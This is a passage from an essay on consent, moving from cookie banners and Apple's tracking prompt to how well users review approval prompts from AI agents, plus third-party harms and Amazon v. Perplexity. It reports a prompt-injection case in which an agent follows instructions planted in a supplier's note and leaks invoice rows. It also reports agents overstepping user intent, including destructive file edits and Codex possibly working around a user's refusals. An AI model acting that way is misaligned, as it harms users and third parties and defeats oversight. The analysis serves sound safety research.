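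Solove would still keep consent, but he proposes that the law treat it as "murky", meaning that it gives a company only a weak and limited permission, which a court may later find invalid. The company would have to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. For example, it could not rely on a click on "accept" to sell a patient's search history to her insurer if she would not have expected the sale and it would harm her.

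This account explains well what a yes is worth, but it is less convincing about refusal. A person who doesn't know what a company will do with her data has a sensible reason to refuse. Doctors must likewise respect a refusal from a patient who has not understood enough to consent. So even if online consent is mostly fictional, it may be worth making refusal effective.

### Apple's tracking prompt

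Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency on iPhones in April 2021. Before an app can track a user across other companies' apps and websites, it must show a prompt that Apple designed. The user can choose "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track", and tracking is off unless she allows it.

Several things make this refusal more effective than one on a typical banner. It takes a single tap, and the app cannot keep showing the prompt until she gives in. She can also turn off all such requests in the phone's settings. Apple forbids developers to lock her out for refusing or to pay her for agreeing. And if she refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise it in different apps, so she doesn't have to trust the developer to respect her answer. A developer might still try to recognise the phone from details such as its model and settings. Apple bans this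 too, but it is much harder to detect.

By 2024 about 44 per cent of users were agreeing to be tracked when shown Apple's prompt, according to an industry figure that Farronato and colleagues cite. On the researchers' own neutral banner, 61 per cent accepted cookies. Apple's question is clear but not quite neutral. The researchers suggest that its wording discourages sharing, and that people may guard phone data, such as their location, more closely than their browsing.

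These refusals cost advertising companies a lot of money. In February 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that Apple's change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, or 8 to 9 per cent of its 2021 revenue. Lotame, an advertising technology company, estimated the combined loss of Facebook, YouTube, Snap and Twitter at nearly $10 billion in the second half of 2021. Both companies had reasons to stress the damage, and other causes are hard to separate from Apple's change, but no cookie banner has had an effect of this size.

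Users could withhold agreement worth billions, but unlike the community with a veto over the mine, they could not sell it, because Apple does not let developers pay for it. Some of the gain may have gone to Apple, which sells advertising in its own App Store. Apple counts the use of data as tracking only when a company combines it with other companies' data, so Apple can use what it learns from its own services without showing the prompt.

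Competition regulators have taken up this complaint. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million over a system in which outside developers often needed users to consent twice to tracking, while one refusal was enough to block it. The authority did not object to asking users about tracking. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million on similar grounds that December. In August 2026 Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that Apple was favouring its own apps, as Holt reports in *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules* (2026). Apple says it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers". In September lawyers brought a £2 billion claim in London on behalf of app developers, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai's *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (2026).

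The regulators' case is about fairness between companies, and Apple could address it by asking users the same question about its own advertising. Apple's prompt still made it easier for users to refuse tracking. Before 2021 they had to find a setting deep in the phone to limit it, and now most of them refuse with a tap. But they can do this only as long as Apple chooses to provide the feature. In October 2025 the company warned that pressure from European regulators might force it to withdraw the feature there.

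### Consent or pay

Apple forbids developers to penalise refusal, so an app cannot charge users who decline tracking. Websites can charge for refusal, and many European newspapers now ask readers to accept tracking or buy a subscription. Meta adopted this model for Facebook and Instagram in the EU in November 2023, starting at €9.99 a month.

Almost nobody pays to refuse tracking. The privacy group noyb, which has filed complaints against Meta, cites industry figures in which 99.9 per cent of visitors agreed to tracking when refusing cost €1.99 a month. Noyb contrasts this with surveys in which only 3 to 10 per cent of people wanted companies to use their data for targeted advertising.

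The second figure depends heavily on the question asked. Few people say they want tracking, but a majority of the Americans in the cookie experiment accepted it when refusing was free. Even so, the gap between 61 per cent and 99.9 per cent is very large for a fee of €1.99. Some of the gap must come from the trouble of entering card details, and from readers who would not pay that site for anything.

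Publishers reply, fairly, that journalism costs money and that nobody has a right to free newspapers. By Dougherty's Complaint Principle, a reader has no obvious complaint about a price as such, any more than the nightclub owner has about a customer who takes his money elsewhere. The complaint is stronger if the fee is much higher than what the site loses when a reader refuses tracking. Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera found in *Paying for Privacy* (2024) that publishers typically charged more than they earned from advertising to a reader who agreed to tracking. The complaint against Meta is stronger still, because a person whose friends and local clubs organise everything on Facebook cannot easily go elsewhere.

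The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between accepting tracking and paying a fee. It advised them to consider offering a free version with advertising that uses less personal data or none.

A year later, in April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places extra duties on the largest platforms. Under the Act, a user who refuses to let Meta combine her data from different services must be able to get a less personalised but equivalent version. The Commission found that Meta had offered no such version between March and November 2024. By the time of the fine, Meta had cut its prices and added a free option with less personalised advertising and ad breaks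 that users could not skip. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for more limited personalised advertising.

Both options are free, whereas in 2023 users had to pay to refuse. But users who choose the second option still share some data for advertising, and Meta still designs the consent screen.

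### Europe's attempt to reduce the prompts

A person who wants to refuse tracking on every site has to refuse many times a week. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site had a banner, an American user would spend about $4 worth of time each week answering them. They calculate that a single choice in the browser would serve people far better than even the best banner, and 62 per cent of their participants said they would prefer a single choice. In France, 62 per cent of the people Bielova and colleagues surveyed were open to a tool that records their preferences once and then answers the banners for them.

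The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025, in a package of changes to digital law described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Article 88b would have required browsers to let people set their preferences once, and websites to obey the signal, with an exception for news media. The Commission also proposed that sites be required to let people refuse in one click and, after a refusal, to wait six months before asking again. Australia's bar on repeated mining applications protects landowners in the same way.

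The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 19 campaign groups asked the EU in September to restore the article. They want a binding signal that people can set differently for each company and purpose, so that a reader could let her newspaper track her and refuse everyone else.

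Opponents of a browser signal can point to Apple. Google makes the most widely used browser and sells more online advertising than any other company, so a rule that moves the consent question into the browser could give Google a great deal of influence over how users answer. That is a good reason for legislators to set the wording and the default themselves, but a weaker reason to leave both to each website, since websites also have a stake in the answer.

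The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position is meant to reduce the number of cookie banners but places no duty on browsers. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, though its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The two bodies must then negotiate a final text with the Commission before the changes can become law.

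Legislators can reduce the number of prompts by letting people refuse once for all sites, or by letting companies go ahead without asking. The Council's position partly takes the second approach. KIberblick reports that the position would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without consent. Many companies already do this, but the legal basis has been in dispute.

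California is closer to the first approach. From January 2027 its law will require browsers to include a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data, and businesses covered by the state's privacy law must obey that setting. Tracking will still be on by default, but a person who finds the setting will only have to refuse once.

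## How well users review the AI actions they approve

Cookie banners are much the same on every site, so users could answer them all with one browser setting. An AI agent's requests vary far more. In one afternoon, a coding agent may ask to read a file, install software, delete a folder and send data to a server. The user has to judge each request or find a way to avoid being asked.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word with another in a file. Codex wrote a one-line shell script that would check that the file existed, make the replacement and search for the result, then asked whether to run it. One option was to allow it and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option would have approved both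 this small change and later edits they had not seen.

### Steps, plans and standing rules

Most agents offer some version of three answers: allow once, always allow, and refuse. "Always allow" creates a standing rule that covers every later matching action, including actions in tasks the user hasn't thought of yet. Some agents also present a plan in ordinary language before they start work. A user who approves the plan agrees to steps that the agent has not yet worked out.

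Broader approval means fewer interruptions, but the user knows less about what it will cover. Landowners in the Northern Territory face the same problem when they agree to exploration before anyone has designed a mine, although a user can usually cancel a standing approval.

Prompts to approve a single step often give users little information. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. Some just ask "Allow this action?" without context. Prompts to approve plans or proposed file edits give more information.

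### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97 per cent of the prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

The same people can evidently say no when they can judge what they are shown. Plans are easier to read than commands, users see them less often, and rejecting one loses little because the work hasn't started. However, a user who rejects a plan may only want a different approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

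Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. By June 2026 about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because someone who read every word would also approve most of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

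Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that checks actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through six that testers had refused.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

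However, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed the same reviewers over time, points the same way. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who checked code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents had simply improved. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

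Anthropic's experiment tested only coding, in a test environment, with one planted command per person. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer would. But even more of them would presumably have missed a less obvious danger. Anthropic published the results when it announced that automated review would become the default, so it had an interest in the result of the comparison.

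Its evidence from real work is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. But users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

In March Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than it should, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who tells Claude to tidy up a proposed change to a program, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that automated review is arguably a step backwards for people who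 do check every action.

### A harmless step in a forbidden sequence

Reading an approval request carefully isn't always enough to catch a harmful action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in one supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

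The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name isn't suspicious. Sending the file breaks the user's instructions only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't show that, so a user who reads every word of it can still approve something he has forbidden.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four prompts to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

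| Prompt | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The details as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | The user's instructions and all earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
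| Statement of consequences | The same facts as the log, with their combined effect in a short statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the statement lists the raw invoice rows as the attachment's source and the auditor as its intended recipient. It doesn't label this a violation, so users still have to compare it with their instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log. But the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the statement may be no better than the log. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

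The statement also has to be accurate. The researchers made sure it was in the experiment, but a real product would need software to work out the consequences. The researchers' own software detected 89 per cent of 120 violations in a separate test. A user who relies on a statement that omits the problem may be worse off than one who has only the log and knows he must read it.

### What a yes tells us

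We can use these figures to calculate how much a user's approval lowers the chance that a request is dangerous. Suppose a share *p* of requests are dangerous, and the user approves a share *u* of the dangerous ones and *b* of the harmless ones. The share of approved requests that are dangerous is then *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 100 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, users shown the conventional prompt approve 55 of them, along with 825 of the 900 harmless ones. So about 6 per cent of what they approve is dangerous, compared with 10 per cent of what the agent asked for. With the statement of consequences, they approve 24 dangerous requests and 772 harmless ones, which brings the share down to about 3 per cent.

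Someone who approves everything has the same *u* and *b*, so his yes provides no information. Anthropic's testers came close to this. They approved 86.4 per cent of the planted harmful commands, so even if they had approved all the harmless ones, their yes would lower a 10 per cent risk only to 8.8 per cent. At the approval rate of testers who had already answered 50 prompts, the risk would fall to about 9.5 per cent.

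A refusal is much better evidence of whether a request is dangerous than an approval is. With the conventional prompt, users refuse 45 dangerous requests and 75 harmless ones, so a refused request has a 37.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. With the prompt that states the consequences, users refuse more often, but the chance is almost the same, at 37 per cent.

The 10 per cent is only an example, and the true share of dangerous requests is probably much lower in ordinary use. If only 10 requests in 10,000 were dangerous and the refusal rates stayed the same, users shown the better prompt would refuse about three more dangerous requests and nearly 600 more harmless ones. In practice people would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and users who rarely see a dangerous request pay less attention.

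### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

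These are self-reports, and the experiment with planted commands suggests that people overstate how carefully they review. But respondents do distinguish between types of access. Three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some agents learn from past answers and stop asking about actions the user has usually allowed. If the user was clicking through the prompts to meet a deadline, the agent would gain a standing permission that the user never chose to give.

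In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

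### Whether light review is reasonable

Users might reply that they approve nearly everything because nearly everything is safe. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent, so an approval rate of 97 per cent is not evidence of carelessness. Reading each request also takes up time that people use agents to save.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt that stated the consequences took users 17 seconds longer than the conventional one and reduced unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points. To estimate roughly what better review is worth, suppose that one request in 10,000 would do serious damage. Over 10,000 prompts, a user would spend about 47 extra hours to avoid, on average, a third of one accident. The extra review is worthwhile only if an accident would do more harm than losing about 150 hours of work.

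By that standard, a developer who keeps backups may be right to skim most requests, since an agent that spoils his code might lose him only a morning's work. Skimming is harder to justify if the agent can reach a company's customer records, or if the damage would fall on someone else. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found permanent loss in 40 per cent of the cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the share in ordinary use is probably lower.

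Some evidence suggests that users match their care to the stakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, found that participants checked less when little depended on the result, when they were short of time or when they trusted the AI. But some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking, so they can hardly have decided that checking wasn't worth it. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. This may be because they use agents more, and so hear about more incidents and answer more approval prompts.

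The reply therefore has some force as a defense of the user, but it doesn't show that his approval is a real check. A user who reasonably decides not to read a request has no view about it, so his yes expresses only his general confidence in the agent. Like the cancer patient who left the decision to his doctors, he may have good reason for that confidence, but his yes is not evidence that the agent deserves it.

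A company can test whether its employees are really reviewing an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the agent's output and recording whether users catch them. A user who misses too many would take a break, move to another task or get more training. Employees who knew about the tests might also read more carefully.

### Rules that users write for themselves

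If people review badly when an agent interrupts them, deciding in advance what it may do might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

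One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. People in a third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40 per cent of the extra actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided on every action and 54 per cent for those with the AI model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the people who wrote rules and those who decided on every action remained statistically reliable.

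Of the 140 rules people set, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision. When the assistant did ask, people usually said yes, approving 67 per cent of the extra actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action. For reading private messages, the figures were 74 and 35 per cent. "Never" would have blocked all the unwanted reading of private information without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

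The experiment can't show why people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk. Those who chose "never" did not get a prompt, so the people who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain why the group as a whole let more extra actions through.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it, and users are entitled to widen a task by approving something new. It seems less likely that the three-quarters who let the assistant read their private messages all wanted it to.

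People in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. An approval step can therefore reassure users without protecting them better, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether it works.

### Narrower permissions and later review

When a user chooses "always allow", the permission often covers anything the agent does with that tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose agent asks to search her files for prices. She is tired of prompts and chooses "always allow". The agent later searches her entire home folder without a prompt because it is using the same tool.

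Their program, ConLeash, lets her allow searches only within the sales folder and asks again if the agent tries to look elsewhere. On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, it let 98.3 per cent of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4 per cent of actions that went beyond the permission. In a trial with 16 people, participants gave limited standing permissions with ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones under ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. These results are encouraging, but Yan's participants showed that people's liking for a prompt is weak evidence that they will judge it well.

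A refusal needs a clear scope too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. When a user blocks an action, agents are supposed to look for another way, which is often what the user wants. But someone who refuses to let an agent read his password file probably doesn't want it to find the password somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

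For changes to files, users could review the result instead of the command. Zhong and colleagues built a system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes for the user's decision in the other three. The user decides after the agent has acted, as in ratification, but he has a real veto because he can still discard the changes and keep his original files. He can also see what the agent changed instead of having to predict it from a line of script.

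An agent still has to ask before doing things that can't be undone, such as reading a password or sending an email. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that agents should ask about fewer actions, because each routine prompt uses up attention that the user will need for a dangerous one. A person who gets five requests can read them all, but by the three-hundredth he is likely to be clicking "approve" out of habit. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers fits this argument. However, the company that supplies the agent usually decides which requests the user will see.

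## AI actions that affect people who were not asked

A user who reads every approval prompt can still consent only for himself. Suppose the man with the invoices had promised his suppliers to keep their prices confidential. If he checked report.csv line by line and approved sending it to the auditor, he would knowingly break that promise with the agent's help.

The argument behind this is short.

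1. Consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it, unless other people have authorised her to speak for them.
2. Many things AI agents do affect claims that other people hold, such as claims to privacy or honest dealing.
3. So a user's approval, however careful, cannot permit those actions on other people's behalf.

The first premise is at least as old as Roman law. Lawyers still cite the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, "no wrong is done to the willing", which goes back to a remark by the third-century jurist Ulpian about a man who sells somebody's son with the son's agreement. The son cannot sue for the insult, because he was willing, but his father can sue for the insult to himself. Similarly, an AI agent's user can't complain about an action he approved, but other people can.

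The second premise needs more care, because an agent can make somebody worse off without wronging her.

### Bids, emails, recordings and photographs

An AI agent bids £205 for a second-hand piano that another buyer would otherwise have got for £180. Nobody asked her, but she had no claim to the piano. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that disappointed competitors have no right to be spared their disappointment unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. If the agent's user is selling the piano and has the agent bid from a second account to push up the price, the agent cheats the other buyer, and the user's approval does not excuse it.

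A rough test is whether the user would wrong the affected person by personally doing the same thing without asking. Plumbers who advertise invite enquiries, so an agent may email twelve of them for quotes. If the user has already hired someone and only wants the quotes to bargain down the price, he wrongs the plumbers by wasting half an hour of each one's time under a pretence. The test is less reliable when an agent changes the scale, because it can email five hundred plumbers as easily as twelve, and people may reasonably object to a practice they tolerated when it took more work.

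Recording a meeting is harder to classify. If one of five people on a call has an agent take notes, the other four can hardly object to his remembering what they said. But a recording is exact and permanent, and usually sits on a company's server. American federal law and most states allow a recording if one participant agrees, while California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. The one-party rule gives the others no legal claim against a recording by someone they chose to talk to, but it doesn't mean that one person can consent for them.

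In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the note-taking company Otter.ai, sued it in a federal court in California. He alleged that its software had recorded a call he joined and that the company used such recordings to train its AI, both without his permission. In its privacy policy, Otter told account holders to get other people's permission where necessary. If an account holder forgets, the company still gets a recording of people who never agreed to it.

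In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon complained that Google's software listened to their calls. The companies had agreed to this without the callers' consent. In February 2025 a judge let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. On that reasoning, a note-taking service counts as a tool like a tape recorder only if its maker cannot use the conversations it records.

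Some note-taking agents appear by name in the list of participants, so people on the call can see that one is present. Whether staying on the call then counts as consent depends, by Simmons's test for silence, on how easily they can object. Colleagues in a weekly meeting can perhaps do so easily. A job applicant who sees the agent in her interview may know what staying implies, but she would risk her chances of getting the job if she began by telling the employer to switch it off.

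Sexualised photographs are a much clearer case. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. An approval prompt would have stopped almost none of this, because the users had asked for the images.

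X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which still gave the women in the photographs no say. Within days it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that January. Ashley St. Clair, who said that Grok had made sexual images of her, sued its developer, xAI. The company sued her in return, alleging that its terms of service required her to bring her case in Texas. She had agreed to those terms as a user, but her complaint was about what other users had done to her with Grok.

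### The user as gatekeeper

A user can't consent for other people, but he can protect them by refusing to approve an agent's action, because he doesn't need their permission to leave them alone. If he refuses to let an agent send an insulting email, he spares the recipient, even if she never learns about it. He may also know a reason to refuse that the agent doesn't, for instance that a colleague on the call is about to discuss her illness.

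How well user approval protects people who were not asked depends on how much users care about them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported after a die roll. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves. About three-quarters were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them. Fewer than one in five were honest when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

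The money came from the researchers, whom participants may not have minded cheating, and nobody had to approve a particular lie. So the experiment is only indirect evidence about approval prompts, but it suggests that people behave worse when a vague instruction leaves the wrongdoing to the machine. A user who approves a plan to "get the best deal" is in a similar position. A prompt that names the person affected and states what the agent will do to them might make the user reconsider.

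Even an honest user has less reason to be careful when someone else bears the loss. By the rough estimate in the previous section, close review is worthwhile only if an accident would cause a loss of more than about 150 hours of work. If the user bears a tenth of the loss and considers only his own share, he will review closely only when the total exceeds about 1,500 hours.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

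A third party affected by an AI assistant's actions can sue, as Amazon did in November 2025. Its suit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself to websites, a step that would have let Amazon block it. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart.

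On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the court decides the case. Search Engine Journal quotes her finding that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". This finding is a legal version of the third-party argument, since a customer could waive his own objection to the assistant using his account but not Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to delete the customer data they had collected there.

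She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out a company even though users had willingly given it their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). But the injunction against Perplexity never took effect. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

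At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as one where "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" (quoted by Stockopedia), which then enters Amazon's computers. On that view, Amazon has a good argument, because a tenant's key doesn't always entitle a guest to the rest of the building.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the user's browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the user's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as meaning a person and classed the assistant as a tool, however advanced.

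They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the company in that case had itself caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in, because the same words define both a crime and a civil wrong.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that one alleged harm was that the assistant might not find the best product or price. That risk falls on the customers who chose to use the assistant, and their consent covers it.

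The judges did not have to decide whether Chesney was right that the customer's permission was not enough. Once they found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers, it no longer mattered whether Amazon had authorised it to. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion's disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon directly. The Ninth Circuit also left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs).

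The ruling may have moved the risk from Perplexity to its users. In a footnote, the court preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers. He recalls that Ticketmaster won a case against RMG in 2007. Ticket brokers had apparently used RMG's software to snatch up concert tickets. If the user of a tool is always the one who acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead.

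Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, in which it relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

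Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. It told Muse's users that unauthorised agents break conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). So Amazon relies on its customers' consent too. But a customer who sends an agent to Amazon has also accepted the terms that keep it out. He has probably not read those terms, so his acceptance is weak evidence of what he wants. Amazon could answer that it doesn't need his agreement, because a shop may decide whom it serves.

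The strength of that answer depends on what Amazon has a claim to. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That seems partly fair. Amazon can't decide whether to deal with an agent that hides what it is, so its complaint about concealment is reasonable. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Like the losing bidder for the piano, a shop has no right to the sale, even if it hopes customers will look at its displays. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, called the ruling "a win for user control", and users do have the better case on this second complaint.

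### What developers tell their models

AI developers also write rules about how their models should treat people other than the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting an instruction, and to favour methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Some prohibitions, including those on direct physical harm, apply even if the user approves the action.

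Outside those prohibitions, the user has much more say than anyone else. The model is supposed to agree with him on a "scope of autonomy", which includes the side effects he will accept. It should avoid bad surprises, which the document defines as lasting harm from actions the user might not have intended. If he wants a secret recording of his colleagues, it will surprise them but not him, so their protection depends on the fixed rules against breaking the law and on the model's judgement.

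Third parties cannot give the model orders either. Under the same rules, text that reaches it through a tool, such as an incoming email, carries no authority. Otherwise anyone could hijack an agent by writing to it, as happened with the supplier's note in the invoice case. But this also means that a plumber's reply of "stop emailing me" is only information about what he would prefer. A considerate model would stop, but a user could tell it to carry on unless a higher rule forbade that.

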